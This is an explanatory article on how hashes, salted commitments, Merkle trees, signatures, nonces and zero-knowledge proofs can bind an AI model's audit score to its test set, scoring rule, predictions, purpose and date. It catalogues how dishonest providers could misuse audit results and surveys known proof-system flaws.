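# Tying AI audit results to a test set, a context and a set of predictions

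## What a verifiable audit claims and how a true result can be misused

A verifiable audit is a test of an AI model whose result outsiders can check without obtaining the model. Companies that train large models usually keep the weights (the numbers, sometimes billions, that training produces and that determine what the model does) secret. A buyer or regulator who reads that such a model scored 92% on a benchmark therefore has to trust the company. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a dishonest company could simply invent the model's outputs, or just the average score.

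A company can make an audit score verifiable by attaching a cryptographic proof to it, or by having a specialised processor sign a report of what it ran. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews the first approach and uses the name "verifiable testing" for proofs that a score comes from the declared test set and the committed model under a specified protocol. Each proof covers only that test set, model and protocol, but it is a file that anyone can copy, keep for three years or attach to a different product. The proof will still pass verification when it is misused in this way, and the reader will end up believing something false.

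Three parties recur in these designs. The provider owns the model and produces the proof. The auditor sets the test and the pass mark. The verifier checks the result, and may be the auditor or a stranger reading the certificate much later.

### One claim and its seven parts

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, use the example of an insurance company whose private model approves or denies customers' requests for payment. Suppose an auditor holds 1,024 past cases, each with the correct decision, and passes any model that gets at least 90% of them right, which comes to 922 cases. The company announces that its model scores at least 90% on the auditor's test set. Written out in full, that announcement has seven parts:

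(M, D, R, P, U, T, s)

M is the model, and D is the test set, which consists of the cases x₁ to x₁₀₂₄ and the correct decisions y₁ to y₁₀₂₄. R is the scoring rule, P is the list of the model's predictions p₁ to p₁₀₂₄, U is the purpose of the audit, T is the time of the run and s is the score. The claim is true if pᵢ = M(xᵢ) for every case, if applying R to the predictions and labels gives s, if s is at least 0.9, and if the run took place at time T for purpose U. A computer that has M and D can check everything except the last condition. The time and purpose of the run can't be calculated from the model and the test set, so somebody has to deliberately include them in the result.

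South and colleagues publish a shorter tuple: the average error over the dataset, a fingerprint of the weights, and a proof that connects them. That may be enough for a reader who wants to check whether the benchmark figure in a research paper is real. A regulator deciding whether the insurer can keep using its model this year also needs the purpose and the date.

### What goes wrong when a part is loose

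Suppose the insurer's model gets 850 of the 1,024 cases right. That is 83%, a clear fail. The company could still report just over 90% in three ways, all with correct arithmetic. If nothing fixes the test set, it can remove 80 of the cases its model got wrong and report 850 out of 944. It could instead edit the answer key to mark 72 of the wrong answers as right, which brings the total to 922 out of 1,024. Or it could correct 72 predictions after the auditor releases the labels.

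The choice of scoring rule can change an audit result by several points. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of the Llama 3.1 language model on a multiple-choice exam. The same outputs scored 51.4% when answers the software could not read were counted as wrong, and 57.4% when those answers were excluded from the total. A provider free to choose the rule after the run could therefore report the higher score.

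A true audit result can also be misused when a vendor serves customers a different model from the one tested. South and colleagues call this a "Volkswagen scenario", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. In their example, a vendor tunes a model for safety, which somewhat reduces its performance, reports the good safety results, and then serves customers the version without the tuning. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a variant in which a seller advertises a model with 70 billion parameters but serves a cheaper one with 8 billion. In *API-TAIL* (2026), a dishonest seller saves money by sending only a fraction of requests to the substitute, so most responses still come from the advertised model.

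Similar substitutions do happen, at least among resellers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades and model switches behind gateways that resell access to several companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers and found two whose "GPT-5" had the statistical fingerprint of glm-4-9b-chat, a small open model. However, accuracy on a mathematics competition fell by only about 2 to 8 percentage points, a surprisingly small drop for so much weaker a model, so the fingerprint is better read as grounds for suspicion than as proof. Resellers also differ from a provider that has just passed an audit of its own model, but in both cases the customer can't tell from the text of an answer which model wrote it. Schnabl and colleagues say their system also prevents honest mistakes, such as mixing up audit results or accidentally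 deploying the wrong version.

Even when a result has the right model, test set, rule and predictions, it can mislead if someone cites it for a use the audit didn't cover. Suppose the auditor tested the insurer's model as a sorting aid, with a human reviewing each decision. The insurer later shows the passing result to a regulator as evidence that the model can deny requests by itself. A model that just reaches the pass mark gets 102 of 1,024 cases wrong, which may be tolerable when a human reviews each decision but alarming when the model's decision is final.

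Presenting an old result as new is called replay. It can happen even if the model has not changed. For example, an auditor might discover that the test cases leaked, replace them and run the audit again. If the company fails the second audit, it can still present the file from the first, and every equation in that file will still hold.

In the remaining misuse, the company tries ten versions of its model, or runs one version ten times with different random settings, and reports the best score.

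### Hashes and salted commitments

Most of the remedies start from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, a set of glossary definitions from the US standards institute, also requires that it be infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, or two different inputs that give the same output. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always returns 256 bits (32 bytes), according to IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function*. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs from it by a single bit, begins 185f8db3.

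If the auditor publishes the hash of the 1,024 cases and their labels, the company can no longer drop 80 cases or edit 72 labels unnoticed. The auditor can do this without publishing the cases themselves. But the hash only identifies the exact bytes of the file. An extra blank line at the end changes the hash completely, and the hash doesn't show whether the test set was well chosen.

The auditor wants the company to commit to its predictions before seeing the labels, but the company does not want to reveal them yet. It could send a hash of the list. However, a hash hides its input only if the input is hard to guess, and a short list of predictions is easy to guess. Twenty yes/no predictions have only 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, so anyone with an ordinary laptop can hash them all in a few seconds at most and see which one matches.

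The cure is a salt, a random string that the company adds before hashing:

commitment = H(salt, predictions)

Cryptographers call the result a commitment. The company later opens it by revealing the salt and the predictions, and anyone can recompute the hash. Luck and colleagues name the two properties that matter. Informally, a commitment is hiding if it leaks nothing about its contents, and binding if nobody can feasibly open it to two different contents. The binding comes from the hash function's resistance to collisions, and the hiding comes from the salt. With a 128-bit salt, an attacker has to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each possible list of predictions, which would take around 10¹⁹ years at a trillion hashes a second.

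The insurer uses the same device to fix a model, by committing to the model's weights. The auditor tests the committed model, and the commitment then publicly identifies that model while the weights stay private.

### Merkle trees

If the whole test set is hashed at once, the auditor must hand over the entire set to show that one case belongs to it, because the verifier has to hash all of it. A Merkle tree removes that problem. The auditor hashes each case, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value is left, the Merkle root.

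With 1,024 cases, the tree has ten levels above the individual case hashes, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. To check one case, a verifier hashes it, combines the result with the neighbouring hash at that level, hashes the pair, and repeats this up to the root. The verifier needs one neighbouring hash per level, so ten hashes of 32 bytes, or 320 bytes, plus the case and its position. Sending every case hash would take 32,768 bytes. For a test set of about a million cases, the verifier needs only 20 hashes.

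*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies such a tree for public logs of website certificates, with a precaution that will matter for audits. Before hashing, a byte with value 0 is put in front of every item and a byte with value 1 in front of every pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, somebody could join two neighbouring hashes into one string and present it as an item, since it would lead to the same root. Each prefix is a domain tag, a fixed label that stops a value made for one purpose from being accepted for another.

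A tree over predictions needs a separate salt for each prediction. Otherwise, the ten hashes that confirm one prediction include the hash of the prediction next to it, and a verifier who knows the neighbouring case can recover that prediction by trying yes and no. In *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for pricing datasets before sale, the seller commits to each data point separately, and the buyer then challenges the seller on random points. An auditor could spot-check predictions in the same way.

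### Signatures, purpose tags and nonces

Hashes and commitments fix contents, but a digital signature also identifies who produced them. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature doesn't keep the message secret, but according to NIST's glossary page *digital signature*, it establishes where the message came from, that nobody has altered it and that the signer cannot later disown it.

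A signature covers exactly the bytes that went into it. If the auditor signs only "passed, 92%", the company can attach that signature to any model. The auditor should sign a single tuple containing the commitment to the model, the root of the test set, a hash of the scoring code, the commitment to the predictions, the score, the purpose and the time.

The auditor can tie a certificate to a purpose by putting a domain tag, such as "sorting aid, human review", at the front of the signed message. A verifier who needs evidence about unsupervised decisions expects a different tag and rejects the certificate. This only works if verifiers insist on the right tag. A regulator who checks only the signature could still accept a certificate issued for another purpose.

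Showing when a result was signed is harder. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document for proving the state of a remote machine, compares several ways to show that evidence is recent. The signer can include a timestamp, but this requires a clock that the verifier trusts, and many protected processors have no such clock inside. Or the verifier can send a nonce, an unpredictable value used once, for the signer to include. If the signed evidence contains that nonce, the signing took place after the verifier sent it. Someone who reads the certificate two years later didn't send the nonce and learns little from it, so a trustworthy date matters more to that reader.

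Birkholz and colleagues also warn that the values in a report may be much older than its signature. In an audit, an insurer could sign last year's score together with a fresh nonce received today. To rule that out, the insurer has to receive the nonce before the test begins, and the proof or report has to cover the run itself.

### Proofs and attestations

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed model produced the committed predictions, which nothing described so far does. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a public statement is true without revealing the private data, known as the witness, that makes it true. For the insurer, the statement contains the commitment to the model, the test set and its labels, the scoring rule and the threshold of 922 correct predictions. The witness contains the weights, the salt and the predictions. The proof establishes that the weights and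 salt match the commitment, that running those weights on the 1,024 cases gives those predictions, and that at least 922 of them agree with the labels.

Luck and colleagues list the properties such a system needs: an honest prover with a true statement always succeeds, a prover who succeeds must possess a valid witness, and the exchange leaks nothing else. The guarantee covers only the statement, so the proof is not tied to a purpose or date unless the statement includes them. Many systems also produce proofs that a recipient can check without contacting the prover. Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues (2026), in *Hermes' Seal*, want this for messages that vehicles broadcast to strangers. Such proofs are convenient but easy to replay, which is presumably why the paper's notation has a domain tag, a nonce and a timestamp alongside the proof.

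Attestation reaches a similar result by trusting hardware. Some processors have a protected area that the machine's owner cannot inspect or tamper with, and the chip signs a report of which code and data it loaded there. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the provider submits its encrypted model, and the auditor submits encrypted test code and data. The protected area runs the test, and the chip's signed report ties hashes of the model, code and dataset to the score. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions. Schnabl and colleagues note that a real deployment needs replay prevention, but they leave it out of their printed protocols, so the report in those protocols does not establish when the test was run.

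The insurer's customers may also worry about whether the audited model is the one deciding their cases. A commitment made during the audit does not establish this by itself. Luck and colleagues describe an extra step in which the company supplies a proof of inference with each decision. This proves that the model behind the published commitment produced that output from the customer's input. An attestation can also show this.

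| Misuse | What prevents it | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Easier test set or edited labels | Dataset hash or Merkle root | It equals the one the auditor published |
| Scoring rule chosen afterwards | Hash of the scoring code, inside the proof or attestation | It equals the agreed code's hash |
| Predictions changed afterwards | Salted commitment made before the labels are out, or a proof of inference | The opening or the proof is valid |
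| Different model deployed | Commitment to the model, plus a proof or attestation for each answer | Audit and answer refer to the same commitment |
| Result reused for another purpose | Domain tag under the signature or in the proved statement | The tag names the use in question |
| Old result shown as new | Nonce set before the run, or a trusted signed date | The nonce is the verifier's own, or the date is recent enough |
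| Best of several runs reported | Nothing inside a single result | |

The comparison values have to come from the auditor. If the insurer supplies both the test set and the hash to check it against, the two will always match.

The cell in the last row is empty because selective reporting involves no false statement and no swapped part. Suppose a weak model has a 5% chance of reaching the pass mark on each attempt. In ten independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one attempt passes, the company can publish it and withhold the nine failures, even though the model, test set, predictions, purpose and date are correctly fixed for all ten. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this effect for Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and found that privately testing ten variants raised the best score by roughly 100 points. The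 effect can also arise when nothing is concealed. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found overstated top scores across public leaderboards, where choosing the highest of many scores selects for luck. A verifier cannot tell from one certificate how many other attempts were made. That requires a separate record, such as an auditor's log of every run that anyone started, and even a complete log will miss private practice runs if the company already has the test cases.

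## Formal guarantees, and failures when part of the claim is left out

Cryptographers define a guarantee as a game against an attacker. The rules specify what the attacker may see and choose, and what counts as winning. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has a meaningful chance of winning. These definitions are narrow, so a dishonest provider can often mislead an auditor without winning any of the games, usually because a hash omits a field or a proof omits a check.

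### The binding and hiding games

In the binding game, the attacker plays the dishonest provider. It publishes a commitment c and then tries to produce two openings, (salt, P) and (salt′, P′), with different predictions P and P′. It wins if

H(salt, P) = H(salt′, P′) = c

For the insurer, P might be the predictions it made before seeing the labels, and P′ the same list with 72 answers corrected.

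Winning this game is at least as hard as finding a collision in the hash function H. A program that wins produces two openings, each of which can be written as a string of bytes, the salt followed by the predictions. The strings differ because the predictions differ, but they have the same hash, so they are a collision in H. Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction. The best general method of finding a collision in SHA-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ hashes, far more than the insurer can compute.

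In the hiding game, the attacker plays the role of a curious auditor and names two equally long lists of predictions, P₀ and P₁. A referee flips a coin to pick one list, commits to it using a fresh salt, and gives the attacker the commitment. The attacker then guesses which list was picked. The commitment is hiding if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than blind guessing, which succeeds half the time.

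Collision resistance does not guarantee hiding. If a good hash function is changed to also output the last bit of its input, collisions remain as hard to find, but every commitment reveals the insurer's last prediction. Proofs of hiding therefore usually treat the hash as a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random value for each new input. Under that assumption, the attacker learns nothing until it tries the right salt, which is infeasible when the salt is 128 bits long.

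Some commitments rest on other assumptions. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) presents a system for proving that a particular language model produced an output. It commits to the numbers inside the network with a point on an elliptic curve, B = ⟨h, G⟩ + rU, where h is the list of numbers, G and U are fixed public points and r is random. This hides h even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, because r makes every point equally likely. The commitment is binding only if the discrete logarithm problem is hard, which means recovering an exponent from the result of raising a known number to it. A large quantum computer could solve that problem, and a provider could then open its old commitments to new values. This is a risk for an audit certificate that people rely on for many years.

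A reduction to a hash collision also gives protection only if collisions are hard to find. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) analyses a Merkle tree that uses a faster hash for its inner nodes. As in any Merkle tree, two different items with valid paths to the same position under one root would yield a collision. But collisions in this node hash are easy to find, so the reduction gives no protection. Kim therefore has to assume that the tree is binding, and explicitly labels this as an assumption.

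### A proof covers only its own statement

Developers build a proof system for a fixed relation R between a public input x and a private witness w. The verifier receives x and a proof, and accepts or rejects. Under the usual definition, the system is sound if a dishonest prover can convince the verifier only with negligible probability. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition in outline. Knowledge soundness is a stronger property, which requires a successful prover to know a valid w.

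Audits need the stronger property, that the insurer knows the passing weights. Suppose a proof showed only that some set of weights matches the insurer's commitment and gets 922 cases right. A hash commitment is 256 bits long, while a large model's weights run to billions of bits, so an enormous number of possible weight files share each commitment, and some of them would almost certainly pass. The statement would therefore be true of nearly any commitment, including the commitment to a model that failed. Kim makes this point about Merkle trees, where almost every root has a valid path for almost any item. Cryptographers define "know" using an extractor, a procedure that could recover the witness (here, the weights) from any successful prover, for instance by rewinding it and running it again. So the insurer must have passing weights that match the commitment, and binding prevents it from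 also having failing weights that match it.

A perfectly sound proof system still proves the wrong statement if the relation R is wrong. Kim notes that a missing check lets the prover establish a weaker statement than intended with probability one.

The insurer's pass mark is an example. Proof systems calculate modulo a large prime p, so they have no negative numbers. To show that a score k is at least 922, a developer might let the prover supply the difference d and then check that d + 922 = k. For the failing model with 850 correct answers, d is −72, which modulo p is the valid number p − 72. The equation holds, so the model passes, as would a model with any other score. To prevent this, the proof also needs a range check that restricts d to between 0 and 102.

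Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024 from 107 audit reports, 16 public disclosures and several bug trackers. They list missing constraints of this kind among the most pressing problems. Developers can avoid writing the constraints by hand if they use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, but somebody still has to write the constraints for the machine itself. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown soundness flaws in machines in production, all of which the maintainers confirmed and patched.

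This record puts the tiny error bounds in security theorems into perspective. Wang proves that a cheating provider succeeds with probability at most

(L + 2)(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃)

for a model with L layers, where the three terms are the chances of breaking the proof system, the commitment and the hash. With 12 layers and 2⁻¹²⁸ for each term, that is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁷. But the theorem assumes that the constraints for every layer faithfully describe the layer's arithmetic, and many of the 141 flaws violated exactly that sort of assumption.

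### Where one field ends and the next begins

The reduction for binding assumed that different openings always give different strings of bytes, which may not be true if the salt can have any length. For example, the salt "AB" followed by the prediction "C" gives the same string as the salt "A" followed by the prediction "BC", so the insurer could open one commitment in two ways without finding a collision.

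Signed certificates have the same weakness. Suppose the auditor signs the hash of the model's version number followed directly by its number of correct answers. Version 19 with 22 correct answers and version 1 with 922 both give "1922", so the auditor's signature on a poor result for version 19 would also be a valid signature on a pass for version 1.

In *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov describe a case that became public in 2023. Several libraries for threshold signatures, which divide control of a signing key among a group, joined the numbers in a list with a fixed separator before hashing them. The bytes of a number can contain the separator, so two different lists could produce the same string. The flaw let one malicious member recover the group's entire private key from a single signature. Libraries maintained by Binance and Thorchain were among those affected. Nguyen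 and colleagues recommend a uniquely decodable encoding, which lets a reader recover the original fields from the bytes alone.

Writing the length in front of each field keeps different lists of fields from producing the same string. Without lengths, the fields "AB" and "C" and the fields "A" and "BC" would both be joined as "ABC", but with lengths they become "2:AB 1:C" and "1:A 2:BC". NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions* (2016) standardises TupleHash, a hash that takes a list of strings and adds the lengths itself, so a developer can't forget them. Type labels also keep a score of 92 from being read as version 92.

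The opposite problem is one value with several encodings. Two programs may write the same certificate with its fields in a different order, so a valid certificate fails the check. That is a nuisance, but inside proofs the problem can be a security hole. The constraints treat x and x + p as the same number, while a program outside the proof that compares bytes treats them as different. In one common field p is about 2.2 × 10⁷⁶, and a 32-byte string can hold numbers up to about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, so every value has five or six encodings. A registry that prevents reuse by recording certificate numbers might therefore accept the same proof five times. Rejecting any public input that is p or larger before checking the proof prevents this. Chaliasos and colleagues treat such checks as the developer's job, outside the proof system itself.

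### Hashing the statement before drawing a challenge

Many proofs start as an exchange between a prover and a verifier. The prover sends a commitment A, the verifier replies with a random challenge c, and the prover sends back a response f. Schnorr's protocol, a standard example, lets a prover show that it knows the secret exponent x in the public value X = Gˣ.

In an example with small numbers, G = 2 and multiplication is modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. If the secret is x = 7, then X = 2⁷ = 13. The prover picks a random a = 5 and sends A = 2⁵ = 9. The verifier replies with c = 3. The prover returns f = a + cx = 26, which is 4 modulo 11. The verifier then checks that Gᶠ = A · Xᶜ, and both sides equal 16.

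This is convincing because the prover must choose A before seeing the challenge. A prover that can answer two different challenges for the same A must know x, since x can be computed from the two answers. If the prover knew the challenge before choosing A, it could make up messages that pass the check without knowing x.

An audit certificate has to convince readers who never exchanged a message with the provider. The Fiat–Shamir method makes this possible by replacing the verifier's challenge with a hash that the prover computes itself. Nobody can predict the hash, so the prover still has to settle on A before it learns c. Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi (2012), in *How Not to Prove Yourself*, distinguished two versions that earlier papers had blurred, where Y is the statement to be proved:

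- weak: c = H(A)
- strong: c = H(Y, A)

In the weak version, the prover doesn't have to choose the statement Y first. It can fix the rest of the proof and then find a statement that fits. In Schnorr's protocol, this lets the prover produce a public value X with a valid proof without knowing the secret behind X. Bernhard and colleagues showed that any procedure for extracting the secret from such a prover would also solve the discrete logarithm problem. So if discrete logarithms are hard, the weak version is not a proof of knowledge.

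The weak version is safe when the statement is already fixed, as with an ordinary signature, where the public key is chosen first. It was unsafe in Helios, a voting system that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had used to elect its board. Bernhard and colleagues found that colluding administrators could cast one malformed ballot containing any number of votes for a candidate, or prevent a result while appearing to behave honestly. Their repair adds the missing elements to the hash input and rejects repeated ciphertexts, which takes almost no extra computation.

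An audit is more like Helios than like a signature because the insurer has plenty of freedom to shape the statement. It chooses the model commitment, the commitment to its predictions and the score it announces. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a forger usually lacks full control over the false statement, and that some part of it looks random. This does little to expose a forgery in an audit, because an honest commitment looks random too. Publishing the model commitment beforehand reduces the insurer's freedom, but hashing every field of the statement removes the problem.

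The distinction was well known after 2012, but developers kept getting it wrong. In *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022), Trail of Bits reported that proofs could be forged in multiple implementations. The error sometimes came from the original research. According to ZKProof, a standards group, the paper that introduced Bulletproofs (short proofs that a hidden number lies in a given range) recommended a hash that left out the public commitment. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) then found 36 weak implementations across 12 proof systems, including one that could have let someone create unlimited currency on a private blockchain. Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024), in *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, reported that the survey covered more than 75 implementations, so close to half had the flaw. They also released a tool,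 Decree, to help developers avoid it.

In a proof with several rounds, hashing the statement once at the start is not enough, because each challenge must depend on all the earlier messages. Nguyen and colleagues found that SnarkJS, a framework used by nearly 5,400 projects on GitHub, derived some challenges from only the latest message. The flaw lasted from May 2021 until it was fixed in May 2023. Including the previous challenge in the next hash fixes it, because each challenge then depends on the whole history. Although the voting system Belenios used the strong version, *How to fake zero-knowledge proofs, again* describes a gap that would let an attacker who controlled the server and the decryption trustees fake a proof.

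The method also lets a dishonest prover retry in private. Suppose a protocol has a one in 2³² chance of accepting a false statement. That may be acceptable in a live exchange, because the verifier sees the first failure and can stop. A prover that computes its own challenges can make about four billion attempts on its own computer and publish only the one that succeeds. This is similar to the insurer publishing the best of ten runs, except that here the published claim is false.

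Proofs that the strong version is secure rely on a random oracle, which real hash functions are not, and researchers have built examples where the method fails for this reason. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* discusses a recent one, calls the situations it covers "highly contrived" and expects no practical attack. Quantum computers are a milder problem for the method than for discrete logarithms. *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* (Don, Fehr and Majenz, 2020) proves that for three-message protocols, a quantum attacker making q hash computations gains at most a factor of order q², though the loss grows with the number of rounds. For an auditor today, both problems are much less pressing than the omission of the statement, which was found in 36 implementations.

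### A separate tag for each use

Suppose the auditor uses the same key to sign receipts, which confirm that a model commitment has arrived, and certificates, which confirm that the model passed. If both consist of a commitment and a date, every receipt also works as a certificate, so the insurer could skip the test. Separate keys would prevent this, and so would a domain tag at the front of each message, as long as the encoding keeps the tag separate from what follows it.

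Standards include the tag at different levels. The one-byte prefixes in Laurie and colleagues' certificate logs distinguish items from inner nodes within a single tree. NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions* lets each application give a hash function its own customisation string, so two applications hashing the same data get unrelated results.

For signatures, NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), also known as FIPS 204, accepts a context string of up to 255 bytes along with the message. The algorithm signs a zero byte, the length of the context, the context and then the message. A second mode, for signing a hash of the message, starts with a byte of value one instead, so a signature from one mode does not verify in the other. The verifier must also supply the context, so a signature made under "audit receipt" fails a check under "audit certificate". However, the context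 is empty by default, and two applications that both leave it empty get no separation between their signatures.

*Verifiable Credential Data Integrity 1.0* (2025), from the web standards body W3C, covers signed digital documents such as licences and diplomas. It defines a "domain" field for the place where someone may use the proof, such as a particular website, and a "challenge" field for a value used once within that domain. Both fields are optional, so a verifier that wants their protection must require them.

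Tags also matter inside proof systems, which use the same hash function for several purposes. Wang gives each part of a proof its own tag, such as "ipa.layer" or "ipa.opening", so that a challenge computed for one part is useless in another. Hermes' Seal, the vehicle system mentioned earlier, uses a four-byte tag.

### Freshness has to come from the verifier

A timestamp written by the signer does not prove when a certificate was signed. The insurer could run its model today, prepare twelve certificates dated the first of each coming month, and send them in on schedule long after it had replaced the model. The signatures would all be valid, and the dates would look plausible.

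A nonce from the verifier rules this out, since a certificate prepared in advance matches 128 random bits with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. But the nonce only establishes the earliest time the work could have been done. The insurer could receive it in March and do the work in September. To establish the latest time, the verifier has to record when the finished certificate arrived. If an auditor signs both times, later readers who trust the auditor's clock can rely on the interval between them.

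The nonce has to cover the run, not just the signature. In a Fiat–Shamir proof, it can be part of the hashed statement, so every challenge depends on it and the insurer has to compute a new proof. Where to place the nonce is also a question for reports from attested hardware.

A fresh proof can concern an old model. The insurer can keep the weights of a model it retired last year and prove their test score again whenever it receives a nonce. The new proof still supports a claim about those weights, since a fixed model with fixed settings gives the same predictions on any day, but it does not support the claim that the insurer uses the model now.

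Some certificates should also work only once. Chaliasos and colleagues describe how Tornado Cash, a service for private cryptocurrency payments, enforces this with a nullifier, a secret value tied to each deposit. When someone withdraws money, the contract checks that the nullifier has never appeared before. The proof alone cannot prevent reuse, since it is equally valid the second time, so someone has to keep a list of used nullifiers.

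### Altered proofs and idle public inputs

A proof is malleable if someone who does not know the witness can turn it into a different valid proof. In Helios, weak Fiat–Shamir proofs let someone cast a ballot related to another voter's without copying it exactly, which threatened vote secrecy. Ganesh, Orlandi and colleagues (2023) warn that attackers can exploit malleability to forge proofs by reusing or modifying parts of honest ones. They add that ruling this out requires a security proof for the non-interactive version, the version most people deploy.

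The property to look for is simulation-sound extractability. The attacker first sees valid-looking proofs of statements it chooses, even false ones, which a simulator produces by controlling the random oracle. If the attacker then produces a new proof, an extractor must be able to recover a witness from it. Bernhard and colleagues showed that strong Fiat–Shamir gives this property to three-message protocols like Schnorr's.

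Groth16, a popular system with very short proofs, is mildly malleable, meaning that anyone can turn one proof into a different-looking proof of the same statement. This doesn't let anyone prove a false claim, but a registry that looks for duplicate certificates by hashing the proof files would miss the copy. The registry should compare the fields of the statement instead.

A more serious problem is a public field that the verifier doesn't check. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies services that run a reward model, which rates a chatbot's answers to help train it. Liao and colleagues took a generic proof of inference for two small models, with the details of the request attached, and tried eight kinds of tampering. The verifier detected changes to the proof and to the output, but it accepted a stale proof and changes to the request identifier, configuration, model commitment,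 verifier identifier or order of proof steps. A reduced version of their own system rejected all eight. Liao and colleagues chose what the generic version would leave out, so the experiment can't show how common such gaps are. It does show that a model commitment printed next to a proof gives no assurance unless the verifier's rule uses it.

A proof gives only partial protection to a field if its constraints just check that the field equals a copy supplied by the prover. Liao and colleagues offer an optional short proof for a blockchain contract, in which the request identifier, model commitment and configuration must equal private copies that the prover supplies. An outsider therefore cannot move a finished proof to another request. The provider can still make a new proof with a different identifier, because it supplies both the identifier and the copy. Liao and colleagues state that acceptance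 by the contract does not imply acceptance by their full verifier.

In an audit, copying is enough for a label such as the purpose or the nonce, because the verifier only needs to know whether the provider made the proof under that label. Copying does not work for the hash of the test set. Either the constraints must recompute that hash from the cases the model processed, or the verifier must recompute it from public cases.

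### What two 2026 designs put into the hash

Wang splits a language model into its layers and proves each one separately, which raises the risk that a provider might combine proofs from different runs. A chain of hashes prevents this. For layer ℓ, the chain value is

c_ℓ = H(c_ℓ₋₁ ‖ B_ℓ ‖ ℓ)

where ‖ means joining strings and B_ℓ is the commitment to the layer's output. The first hash in each layer's Fiat–Shamir transcript, the running record from which the challenges come, is

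T₀ = H(c_W ‖ c_ℓ₋₁ ‖ c_ℓ ‖ ℓ ‖ shape tag)

Here c_W is the Merkle root of the model's weights. The shape tag is a hash of the circuit's size and layout, so nobody can reuse a transcript with a different circuit. Changing the weights, the layer number or any earlier layer's output changes every challenge that follows.

The formula has no nonce, purpose or date, so an old proof bundle for the same model and input remains valid indefinitely. Wang also notes that c_W identifies a set of weights but does not show that they belong to the model the user has in mind. Showing that requires a trusted public registry.

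To save time, an auditor may verify only some of the layers. Checking 3 of 12 at random catches a single altered layer 25% of the time, or 94% of the time over ten independent runs. The provider must not learn the selection before it commits to all the layers, and Wang suggests deriving the selection from a hash of those commitments. That looks like a mistake for small samples, because a provider could re-randomise its commitments in private until the hash selected only unaltered layers. Each attempt would have a 75% chance of success, so the provider would rarely need more than a few. The auditor should select the layers itself, after receiving the commitments.

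VRMaaS covers more of the context. Its request identifier is a hash of the service, the requester, digests of the prompt and the response, a nonce and a policy identifier, and each kind of hash has its own tag. The nonce also serves as a salt that protects short prompts from guessing. The Fiat–Shamir transcript covers the proof steps, their order and the commitments. The request, verifier and configuration identifiers are in the exported package, which has its own digest, so their protection depends on the auditor checking the whole package against the intended request.

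In tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the full verifier rejected all 13 kinds of tampering and accepted the untouched control. It also rejected substituted prompt digests, response digests, nonces and policies. On the blockchain route, binding the request added 32 bytes and raised the transaction fee by about 6%, so cost is a poor reason to leave these fields out.

The weak spot in VRMaaS is the input, because the proof begins only after the software has split the text into tokens and looked up their numerical values. The identifier names a prompt, but the proof does not show that this prompt produced those numbers. Liao and colleagues state that the implemented proof does not cover this conversion. NanoZK's design includes the lookup as its first layer.

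| Part of the claim | Wang's NanoZK | VRMaaS, by Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Merkle root of the weights, in every layer's transcript | Registered commitment, linked to the proof steps |
| Input | Token lookup proved as the first layer | Digest in the request identifier, with no proof of the lookup |
| Settings | Circuit-shape tag | Configuration identifier and order of steps |
| Purpose | Absent | Policy identifier could name it |
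| Freshness | Absent | Requester's nonce |

An auditor could fill the gaps in NanoZK without changing its constraints. The chain of hashes starts from a fixed public value. Replacing that value with a hash of the auditor's nonce and a purpose tag would make every later link, and therefore every challenge, depend on both. The verifier could recompute the new starting value almost instantly.

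## A worked prototype: auditing a vehicle's object detector

Hermes' Seal, published in March 2026 by Hasan and colleagues, some of whom work at NIST, lets a vehicle prove claims about what its cameras detected without revealing the footage or the software. One of its two applications is an audit of the vehicle's object detector, the model that finds pedestrians, signs and other objects in images. Hermes' Seal has the nonce and purpose tag that NanoZK lacks, but it proves much less about the model than NanoZK does.

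The auditor is an "enforcing authority", such as the US road safety agency NHTSA, which issues a set of challenge images. The vehicle runs its detector on them and publishes a proof that the detections were good enough. The authority could verify the proof, or another car could verify it before relying on the first vehicle's data.

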